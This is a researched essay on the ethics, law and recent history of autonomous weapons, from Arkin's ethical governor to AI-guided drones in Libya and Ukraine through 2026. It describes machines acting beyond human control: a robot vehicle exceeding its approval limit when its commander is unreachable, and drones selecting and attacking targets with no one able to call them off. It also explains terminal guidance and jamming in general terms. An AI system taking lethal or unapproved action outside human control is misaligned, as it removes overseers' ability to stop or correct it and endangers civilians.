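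Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech with US Army funding, thought machines might behave better than soldiers. He cited an Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians. A robot has no comrades to avenge, and because it does not have to shoot first to save itself, it can wait until it is sure. Arkin added that a robot need not suffer from the "scenario fulfillment" that experts suspected on the Vincennes.

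In 2007 he proposed a program called an ethical governor, which would check every attack before the robot fired. In simplified form, its rule is:

fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one order requires the attack

The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the army's rules. If the program cannot establish that an attack is allowed, the robot does not fire.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argued that a robot can obey a rule such as "do not attack civilians" only if it can recognise a civilian. He thought robots lacked good enough sensors, a definition of a civilian that a programmer could write down, and the common sense to understand what people were doing. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian, in effect, as anyone who is not a combatant. That definition includes no visible features for a camera to detect, and in many wars the fighters wear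 the same clothes as everyone else.

Heller (2023) answers that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly and never panics. Decades of psychology show that no such soldier exists, and Heller concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before machines follow the law better than people do. Heller is right about people, as the Uruzgan strike showed, but the strike also weakens Arkin's case. The Predator crew sat in Nevada, in no danger, and still mistook families for Taliban because they expected to find Taliban. A machine that feels no fear can still have such expectations built in by its training data.

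Machines may also make mistakes in batches. A soldier who misreads a gesture may kill one person, but if a program misreads it, every copy will make the same error until someone notices. An army using such programs could therefore kill far more people by mistake on its worst day than an army of soldiers with the same average error rate.

Obeying the law may not be enough either. Scharre tells of a little girl in Afghanistan who walked around his hidden team of American soldiers, apparently scouting for the Taliban. As he reads the law, she was a lawful target, but nobody on the team considered shooting her. A robot that only followed the law would have fired. Arkin could reply that armies often set stricter rules than the law does and could forbid robots to attack children, but such rules only cover cases that someone thinks of in advance. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium on such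 weapons until they can match human soldiers.

### A soldier who gives up

Suppose an armed drone with no link to its operators searches a field and finds an enemy howitzer. One soldier beside the howitzer has put down his rifle and raised his hands. A second lies still in the grass. Two farmers are working 60 metres away.

The drone must first distinguish lawful targets from everyone else. Both soldiers are in uniform, so a program that separates soldiers from farmers will label them correctly and still misjudge whether they may lawfully be attacked. The 1977 protocol forbids attacks on soldiers who clearly show they want to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. Lawyers call such soldiers *hors de combat*, or out of the fight.

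Engineers could train a program to recognise raised hands, though it would have to tell surrender from waving to a driver. The soldier in the grass is a harder case, because the law allows an attack if he is asleep or waiting in ambush but not if he is unconscious from a wound, and all of these may look the same from above. The protocol requires that a person of doubtful status be treated as a civilian, but has no matching rule for a soldier who may be wounded. A programmer could add one and make the drone hold its fire, though this would spare some ambushers. Arkin's argument is strongest here, since that risk is more acceptable for a drone than for a patrol.

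Proportionality is a separate test, which applies if the drone aims at the howitzer, a lawful target. The attacker must ask whether the expected harm to the farmers would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The test cannot justify aiming at the man with his hands up, whatever the military gain. The law gives no formula for weighing harm against advantage. If the gun is about to shell a town, a small risk to two farmers may be acceptable. If the gun has run out of ammunition, the same risk probably isn't acceptable, and the drone's camera cannot show which is true. A commander could set a rule before launch, such as no attack with civilians within 50 metres. But the farmers are 60 metres away, so the drone would attack even if the gun no longer mattered. Lawyers also disagree about whether wounded soldiers near a target count towards the harm. The International Committee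 of the Red Cross thinks they do, while the Pentagon's law of war manual has taken the opposite view.

The last test is whether the attacker can call off the attack. Diving from 300 metres away at 30 metres a second, the drone takes ten seconds to arrive. If the second soldier sits up after five seconds and raises a hand, the attacker must cancel. A remote pilot could do that, and so could the drone if its software recognised the gesture. The drone might do better on this test than a person with a rifle.

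Someone must also accept the surrender. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers waved white cloth at a small unarmed American drone, whose operators on a battleship could see them. According to military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, an American helicopter crew in Iraq reported in February 2007 that two men wanted to surrender, then killed them after a military lawyer advised that nobody could surrender to an aircraft. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) argues that robots need not kill at all, since an army can also defend its country by deterring, wounding or capturing its enemies. A robot that could take prisoners would be an improvement, but a drone that destroys itself in the attack cannot take any.

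### Dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher, and Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued that killing someone is so serious that a person must consider whether to do it and be able to decide against it. In their view, a machine cannot understand what a life is worth. It treats its victim as a set of measurements that match a target, which violates the victim's dignity even if the victim is a lawful target and dies painlessly. This argument applies even if the machine makes no mistakes.

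Critics answer that people killed in war have never received this kind of consideration. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the people in it, and nobody decides which particular person a mine will kill. A conscript with a family might also prefer facing a machine that kills fewer people by mistake to facing a human enemy who thinks carefully before shooting. If the choice were between more deaths and fewer but less dignified ones, it is hard to see why dignity should always take priority.

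The gunner comparison is imperfect because someone decided to shell that particular trench, whereas with an autonomous weapon, perhaps nobody decided anything about the place or the people. But on that reasoning the argument also applies to mines and long-range searching weapons, not only to AI, and many of its supporters would accept that. It is stronger against weapons that target people than against those that target radars or ships, whose crews die because of the object they are in.

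### Faster wars and easier wars

The 1973 warning that governments would fight more readily without pilots to lose also applies to autonomous weapons. So does Strawser's reply that a known danger to a soldier outweighs a guess about politicians. Autonomy also removes a limit on how many battles a force can fight. A remotely piloted force needs crews for each battle, and the US Air Force was short of crews in 2015.

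Another worry is that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict faster than people can stop it. Suppose two countries' autonomous ships patrol the same strait, each with orders to return fire within a second. If one misreads a radar signal and fires, dozens may be shooting before an admiral can intervene. Writers on the subject compare this with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points within minutes. Exchanges can halt trading, but two hostile navies have no shared authority that can halt them both. DARPA's 1983 plan had already mentioned commanders' worries about autonomous systems in the move from peace to war, when the rules for opening fire may change quickly.

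Defenders reply that ships have carried automatic guns since 1980 without starting a war. Those guns shoot only at what comes toward the ship, however, and the danger lies in weapons that search for targets. Defenders also say that frightened people start wars by mistake, and that a robot can let the other side shoot first because nobody dies if it is hit. Critics cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. One good decision proves little about people in general, but Petrov had a few minutes to think, which a rule requiring a response within one second would not have allowed.

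Both sides mostly reason from imagined crises. The fairly modest practical lesson is that governments can let people make the slower decision of whether to open fire first, even if machines handle defence.

### A report, a campaign and a letter

In 2009 Sharkey, Sparrow, Asaro and the physicist Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before armies acquired them. It argued that such weapons could not meet the tests of distinction and proportionality, would lack the compassion that can restrain a soldier, and would leave nobody to hold responsible. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of charities and advocacy groups, launched publicly in London in April 2013.

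States took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014. Human Rights Watch (2016) credited the campaign for a ban with prompting those talks, and replied to 16 objections to a ban. Supporters most often cite the precedent of blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before any army had used them in war. Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* also makes this comparison. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because few armies thought they needed blinding lasers.

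The campaign also recruited scientists. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that he became involved after an email from Human Rights Watch. He does not want to ban missile defences, which he calls autonomous but not lethal because they aim at missiles. However, a Patriot missile defence system has shot down a Tornado with its crew aboard. An article in Quillette counts Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode as lethal autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, and suggests that this is why countries that own them consider a ban premature.

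In July 2015 Russell and other researchers released an open letter through the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, and several thousand AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it. The signatories argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power starts building them, they will become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and reach terrorists and dictators. They said little about dignity or the law, and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

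The prediction about cost was plausible, but if it is right, a ban would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell a remotely piloted drone from an autonomous one when the difference is a software update. In 2018 the institute followed the letter with a pledge, whose signatories promised not to help develop such weapons.

### Control or command

Article 36, a small British organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase described something to require as well as something to ban, and diplomats could discuss it even when they could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. CNAS, a Washington think tank, has separated the moral question of what makes control "meaningful" from the engineering question of what makes it "effective".

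Hepworth and colleagues find four elements in most definitions: trained operators with reliable information, a way for them to intervene and enough time to use it, a weapon that behaves predictably, and someone accountable for the weapon throughout its life.

The 2003 Tornado shootdown shows what the phrase adds to "in the loop". The crew was in the loop because a person approved the launch, but they had little time or outside information and had learned to trust the computer. Their approval therefore lacked at least the first two elements.

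Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless want to replace the phrase with "meaningful human command". They argue that an enemy can jam the link that control depends on, and that constant supervision wastes a machine's speed. In what armies call mission command, officers explain the purpose of a mission, set limits and let their subordinates work out the rest. Hepworth and colleagues propose that machines get their orders the same way, and that the unit as a whole be accountable.

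Their example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and sets the vehicle to request approval before making any change that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request, gets no reply because it is in a radio dead zone, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the request arrives.

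This is sensible for an ambulance but would be alarming for a weapon, because nobody can usefully approve an attack after the missile has hit. In the example, the machine exceeds its limit when its commander cannot be reached, which is the situation that first worried people. An army could set limits that the machine must never cross, but it would then need to decide which ones, and that is most of the old argument about control. The proposal honestly describes how officers already use people, but it is weak because mission command depends on mutual trust, a principle that by the paper's own account does not apply to machines.

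### What nine publics think

Campaigners often appeal to public conscience. The appeal has a legal basis in the Martens clause, first adopted at The Hague in 1899, under which people remain protected by the principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies. Campaigners argue that if most people find killing by machine abhorrent, the law should already count against it.

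For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adults online from late January to early March 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate", with 4 as the midpoint. Three uses were lethal and three were not, and each set ranged from AI giving advice to AI acting alone. Respondents also answered separate questions about moral principles. The table gives average answers in four of the countries.

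| Question | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
| AI recommends evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| AI controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 | 5.14 |
| AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| AI suggests attacks during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 4.93 |
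| AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |
| *Agreement:* machines should never decide life and death without human control | 6.17 | 6.12 | 6.13 | 6.14 |

The autonomous defence system came last in all nine countries, but its average fell below 4 only in the United Kingdom. The last two rows are hard to reconcile, because people agreed almost unanimously that machines should never decide life and death alone but gave a middling score to a machine that does so.

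The wording probably explains part of this. The question described a defence system, which sounds more acceptable than a weapon sent out to find targets. It also described the system as destroying "enemy units", which assumes that the system identifies them correctly and so leaves out Sharkey's objection. Many people who were sure of the principle were also unsure how to apply it. In these four countries, between 23 and 33 per cent of respondents gave no rating for this item, while no more than 10 per cent skipped the question of principle.

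Jungherr and colleagues also examined which attitudes were associated with support for the six uses combined. Support was 0.45 points higher for each one-point rise in how beneficial people thought AI was for society, and 0.17 points higher for each one-point rise in willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons had almost no association with support (−0.01). For the autonomous defence system alone, moral opposition was associated with lower support (standardised coefficient −0.17), but perceived benefits had a stronger association (0.74).

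People who thought AI was risky were slightly more supportive of military AI, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some respondents may want their own country to have a dangerous technology if its rivals will have it. The survey cannot confirm this, but if it is true, warnings about an arms race, like the one in the 2015 letter, may persuade some people to support joining one. The sample left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

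Campaigners and defence ministries could both cite this survey accurately, because people overwhelmingly rejected machines deciding who dies, yet in eight of the nine countries the average respondent did not reject an automatic system that kills enemy forces. The appeal to public conscience therefore supports a rule that people must control lethal attacks much more strongly than it supports a ban on every weapon that can fire by itself.

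## From remote pilot to onboard guidance: Libya and Ukraine, 2020–2026

In March 2021, UN investigators tracing breaches of an arms embargo reported that autonomous weapons had hunted soldiers in Libya. Diplomats in Geneva were still arguing about whether to ban such weapons. The investigators' report described an offensive that Libya's UN-recognised government began in March 2020, with Turkish help, against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander who had been attacking Tripoli. By early June, the government had driven Haftar's troops away from the city.

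According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), either large drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating troops and their supply convoys. The panel added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity", meaning they did not need a link to a person. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish loitering munition with four rotors, small enough for one soldier to carry. It can dive on a target under a pilot's control or steer itself using a camera and image-recognition software.

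The claim takes up two sentences of a 548-page report, and neither gives a date, place or number of dead for any attack by a Kargu-2. The report's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties" in a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air defence vehicles. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross teaching case by Rešlová, reprints an article from The Verge that took the casualties to be his soldiers instead. The panel identified the Kargu-2 in Libya on 27 May, two months into the offensive, so it is unclear how much of the retreat involved the drones. The drones may also have been linked to an operator during any attacks, even if they could attack without a link.

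*The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, likewise notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Zak Kallenborn, one of the first writers to draw attention to the report, thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used their recognition software. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more doubtful, partly because howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the battle.

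Turkish officials denied the story. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. According to the EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack until the last moment. Both men had an interest in selling drones, and STM had advertised "machine learning algorithms" that could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc."

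The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and could attack without a data link, but not that one of them chose and killed a person. Better evidence from wreckage might not have helped much because, as Kallenborn put it, "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, took the report as a reason to finally settle the definitions, which was reasonable regardless of what had happened outside Tripoli.

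Although the headlines were about the Kargu-2, the panel also listed a Harpy, the Israeli munition that dives on radars, among the weapons that reached the government's side, without naming a supplier. If anyone launched it, they used an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, which does not require artificial intelligence.

### Putting a person back in the loitering munition

For most of the twenty years before Libya, loitering munitions had been moving toward more human control. The Harpy could operate without a person because it only had to detect a radar's signal. Software of the time could not reliably recognise trucks and guns, so manufacturers added a camera and a radio link that let a person identify them.

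The first loitering munitions were autonomous, but remotely piloted versions later replaced them for most jobs. The Harpy's successor, the Harop, sends video to an operator who can choose a target and abort the dive. Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020. The American Switchblade fits in a backpack, and soldiers in Afghanistan were using it by 2012. Its operator could call off the strike in the last seconds if a civilian appeared, which is impossible with a mortar bomb.

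Image recognition reopened the question because it could in principle do the operator's job. It also changed the kind of mistake a weapon could make. Kallenborn pointed out that a child walking down the street does not carry a high-powered radar, so a Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, would ignore the child. Image-recognition software might misidentify the child as a soldier.

### The last few hundred metres

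The war in Ukraine made the smallest attack drones common. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches live video from its nose, through goggles or on a screen, and flies it into the target. The drone costs hundreds of dollars rather than millions. Its radio link needs a line of sight, like that of the television-guided aircraft of the 1970s, and the link tends to fail just before the hit.

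One reason is terrain. Suppose the pilot's antenna stands 5 metres high, the target is 10 kilometres away on flat land, and a ridge 60 metres high lies halfway. A straight line from the antenna over the top of the ridge passes 115 metres above the target. When the drone drops below that line, the ridge blocks its signal, and the pilot loses the video just as the dive begins. Trees and buildings near the target can also block the signal at lower heights.

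Jamming is the other reason. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with noise, and radio power in open air falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone, the jammer is half a kilometre away, and both transmit at the same power, then at the drone:

jamming power ÷ pilot's power = (10 ÷ 0.5)² = 400

Armies put jammers on the vehicles and trenches they want to protect, so the drone flies toward the noise and away from its pilot.

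With terminal guidance, a small computer on the drone steers it over the last stretch of the flight. The pilot flies toward the target, identifies it and marks it on the screen while the link still works. The software stores an image of the marked area. In each new frame, it finds the area that matches best, measures how far that area is from the point the drone is flying toward, and turns the drone to close the gap. Because the camera and computer are both on board, the drone needs no signal once the target is marked. Fido, the homing torpedo of 1943, steered in much the same way, using the noise in its left and right hydrophones.

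In *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, Velhan describes TFL-1, a Ukrainian system that takes over from the pilot for the last 400 to 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 14 to 18 seconds. A truck moving at 10 metres a second travels up to 180 metres in that time, so a drone that kept going straight after losing its pilot would miss by a long way.

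Simple tracking software follows a pattern of light and dark and cannot tell whether it is a tank or an ambulance. If smoke covers the target or another vehicle passes in front, the software may start following something else. Engineers can reduce this problem by training the software to recognise kinds of objects, such as vehicles, so that it can find the target again after losing it. This also enables the drone to find vehicles that nobody marked as targets.

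The pilot can cancel the attack only while the link works. If the link fails, which is when terminal guidance is most useful, the pilot can't stop the drone even if a soldier surrenders during the dive.

Ukrainian volunteers raised money for such drones before the army bought them in large numbers. Militarnyi's *FPV drones with autonomous guidance system emerge in Ukraine* reports an appeal by Serhii Sternenko for 50 million hryvnias, enough for over 1,300 drones at about 38,000 hryvnias (roughly $1,000) each. Sternenko said Russia had already been testing the technology for more than a month. Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, and in May 2025 Russian developers announced mass production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with its own homing system. An operator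 still picked the target in both countries' systems.

### A pilot on a glass thread

Another way to counter jamming is to keep the remote pilot but replace the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone carries a reel of thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it as it flies. Pulses of light in the fibre carry video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Neither radio jammers nor ridges can block these pulses, and the drone gives off no radio signal for an enemy to detect. Russia began using such drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine soon did the same.

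Fibre-optic drones share some drawbacks with John Lay's and Louis Brennan's torpedoes of the 1870s, which also trailed wires to the shore. The length of the fibre limits the drone's range, and the reel takes up weight that could otherwise be used for explosives. Branches can snag or cut the fibre, and sharp turns are risky.

STM, whose drone started the argument about Libya, now sells a piloted Kargu with a range of 10 kilometres and an optional fibre-optic cable. A person controls this version until impact.

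The table compares the arrangements step by step. The last column describes a drone that works the way the reports discussed below claim, with no link after launch.

| Step | Radio-piloted drone | Fibre-optic drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Drone that picks its own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Software, inside an area a person set |
| Identify | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Software, if anything does |
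| Choose | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, by marking it | Software |
| Release | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, by switching on the guidance | Software |
| Steer | Pilot, while the link lasts | Pilot | Pilot, then software | Software |
| Call off | Pilot, while the link lasts | Pilot, unless the fibre breaks | Pilot, while the link lasts | Nobody |

Armies can counter jamming without letting machines select targets, though people sometimes argue otherwise. Terminal guidance and fibre, shown in the two middle columns, both work despite jamming near the target and leave the choice of target with a person. Neither reduces the need for pilots, since each drone still occupies someone for most of its flight. A shortage of trained people, such as the US Air Force had with its Predators, therefore gives a military reason to delegate more to machines even without jamming.

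### Seven manufacturers and a moving vehicle

By September 2026 Ukraine was testing terminal guidance against set standards. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial that the ministry ran with Brave1, the government's programme for bringing new military technology to the front. Seven companies entered multirotor drones that could carry at least 2 kilograms. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

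Three attempts are not many. If a system hits with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is:

chance of at least two hits in three = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

A system that hits half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing. The chance rises to 78 per cent for a system that hits 70 per cent of the time, and a system that hits 90 per cent of the time nearly always passes. If all seven systems had hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would have been about 6 per cent. Most of them therefore probably hit more often than that, but the result cannot show how much more often, or which of the six was best.

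The published rules also cover only whether a drone hits its target. They don't mention smoke, civilians or a second vehicle that the lock could jump to. They are a reasonable starting point for a buyer choosing a guidance system that a pilot will aim, but they would be a poor test of a drone that chose its own targets.

The ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the beginning of the year. This is plausible, since Ukrainian units were already using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to attack targets, but it is hard to interpret. The announcement gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 50 hits a month to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. It also leaves out misses. Hits would rise tenfold if the army flew ten times as many guided drones with no improvement in guidance, so the figure is evidence that units use the technology more widely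 but reveals little about how well it works.

The ministry wrote that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". The Czech report *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (První zprávy, 2026) gives Brave1's version, in which the operator decides when to switch on the autonomous mode. Those statements describe a semi-autonomous weapon only if the operator has already marked a particular vehicle. This condition made no difference in the trial, because there was only one vehicle.

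Ukraine uses the same division of work against Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at its cities. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors* describes a system, tested in combat in the Kharkiv region, that automates 95 per cent of an interception. An operator picks a Shahed on a display and orders the attack, and the interceptor flies to it, recognises it and rams it. The operator can cancel at any time. The remaining 5 per cent includes the choice of target, so the percentage measures the labour saved, not the machine's share of the decision. Because a Shahed has nobody aboard, this is the least controversial use of the technology, although the defenders still have to avoid other aircraft.

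### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published an article titled *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. The article's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer who spoke to the magazine at a Ukrainian embassy event in London.

Kokhanovskyy said a Ukrainian team sent ten quadcopters toward the front in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of that year. The drones flew a preprogrammed route to a set area and switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and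 we know everything will be dead." Two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026).

If this is accurate, people chose the area and the time, and software found and attacked the targets. The drones would then have been more like a minefield than a piloted drone, except that they searched for their victims. Nothing in Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the software distinguished soldiers from anyone else, or fighting soldiers from wounded ones. Farmers and medics would have been safe only if the team was right in believing that none were in the area.

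The evidence is one man's account, and reports differ on his connection to the test. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports him as saying that his company's aircraft did the killing, in a trial the company has not repeated. The Hungarian site PCWPlus, in *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, reports that his current company, Aero Center, was not involved and that he had first-hand knowledge of the test. The German broadcaster ntv, in *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), presents the whole story as a manufacturer's claim.

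It is also unclear how anyone counted two dead. Kokhanovskyy said there was "no connection to the drone at all" and "you cannot see the video". If so, nobody could have watched the attacks through the drones. Someone may have had a separate reconnaissance drone overhead, found the bodies later, or overheard a Russian radio report. These sources would justify different degrees of confidence that an autonomous drone killed the men, in an area where shells and piloted drones were killing people every day.

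The man who told this story makes drones, so he has a commercial reason to describe a frightening one. But the story embarrasses a government that says a human always decides, and he told it at that government's own event. It is plausible, since the parts existed by 2024 and a crude version would not need to be very good at telling targets apart. Without a unit, a date, a recording or a second witness, though, the account supports only the conclusion that it could have happened.

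### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The better-documented case is a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian investigators had concluded that artificial intelligence chose the final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the investigators' evidence.

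The drone was a Molniya, a cheap winged type. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. Inside the Molniya, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer about the size of a playing card that costs a few hundred dollars. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that Nvidia does not sell it in Russia but that it is available on the resale market. In the computer's unencrypted contents, the investigators found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. They also found code that they said showed what kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack.

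They reconstructed the attack from this. An operator sent the drone to a particular petrol station. As it approached, its software searched for a target it had been trained to recognise, reportedly propane tanks, and steered towards it. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching its target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account, reports that it crashed into a wall and that the debris killed the three people.

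Investigators have physical evidence here of a kind that is missing for Libya and Chasiv Yar. The missing antenna is the strongest part, because a drone that cannot receive a signal had no pilot at the end. But a drone can fly without a pilot and still not choose its target, as the V-1 did. It can reach a fixed point by comparing its camera view with stored pictures, so the conclusion about AI targeting depends on the recognition code. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also emphasises that this code was readable. The code shows what the drone was able to do, but investigators would need a recording or a log of its decisions to know what it did in its last seconds, and Meduza's summary mentions neither.

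Some of the evidence also comes from other aircraft. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two of several Molniyas that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the drones' computers. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. So journalists have seen that Russia sends such computers to Zaporizhzhia, but the contents of the code and the link to these deaths rest on the findings of Ukrainian officials and experts, who represent one side in the war. Their account is detailed and consistent, but it would be stronger if they let an outside laboratory examine the code.

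If the published accounts are accurate, a person chose the petrol station, although headlines called the drone fully autonomous. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone could be semi-autonomous if the station's propane tanks count as a specific target group, as a column of vehicles does for the CBU-105 bomb. It would be autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank it came across on the way. It is unclear from the accounts how far from the station the software could search for targets.

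By this account, the software was aiming at a container and hit a wall; it did not choose the people who died. In this history's terms, the deaths were an unintended engagement because the machine's target was the container, though whoever sends explosives to a petrol station in a city must expect people to be there. The human decision accounts for most of what was wrong with this attack. A pilot with a working link could have done the same thing, and might have flown round the building and set off the tanks, but could also have seen the people and turned away.

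In August 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross told diplomats, in a statement that Rešlová also reprints, that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, in places without civilians and under close supervision. A drone with no antenna flying over a petrol station in a city falls outside most of those limits.

### How common it is

Reports from Ukraine use the word "autonomous" for several practices, and the most common involves no choosing by the drone. According to Janes, a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass in September 2026 that most Ukrainian drones striking inside Russia flew autonomously along preprogrammed routes, while operators actively controlled some of those sent against valuable targets. The Kettering Bug also flew a preset course, though its navigation was far worse.

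Guidance to a target that a person has marked is now ordinary. Ukraine buys it from several manufacturers to a common standard, Russia produces its own, and other armies are following. Two types of German one-way attack drone passed live-fire trials in November 2026, and the first deliveries are due before the end of the year (Höller 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*).

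Drones that select their own targets are still being tested. Meduza writes that both sides have so far used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator has already chosen. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. According to Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, Ukraine is also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, though no deaths from them had been reported by August. Ukraine's tests are hard to reconcile with the ministry's assurance that humans make the decision to carry out a strike, unless that means only the decision to launch.

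The publicly reported deaths therefore number at most five: two soldiers, according to one man, and three civilians, whom the drone was probably not aiming at. Neither case firmly establishes that an AI system has selected and killed a person. For well over a century, older weapons have killed people whom nobody chose, so such a killing would be a first only for weapons that use image recognition.

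The count of five is surely unreliable. A drone leaves little behind when it explodes, and its owners have no reason to disclose what its software was doing. Investigators learned about the Molniyas largely because some failed to explode and Russia had not encrypted them, which it could easily start doing.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting. The incentives are real, because the computers are cheap, as the 2015 open letter predicted, and one person could launch many drones that need no pilot. There are also military reasons to hold back. A drone that attacks the wrong truck is wasted, and one that attacks everything it detects is useless near its own side's troops. The second problem limits such drones to places where an army is sure it has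 nobody of its own, such as a city behind enemy lines.

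## Computers that propose the targets, 2017–2026

While engineers in Ukraine automated the last seconds of an attack, the American and Israeli militaries automated the search for targets. Their software sorts through images, intercepted signals and other data and proposes targets. A person then approves each one and orders the strike. Igloo White did much the same in Laos with sensors that detected trucks, but the newer systems can cover whole countries, and at least one proposes individual people as targets.

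A program that proposes targets for a person to approve is a decision-support system. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon does not cover it, because a person selects the target. That person's decision is a stronger check the more they can find out before approving.

### From sensor data to a strike order

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a Georgetown University study, describes how soldiers practise with it. They find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out any they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and shoot.

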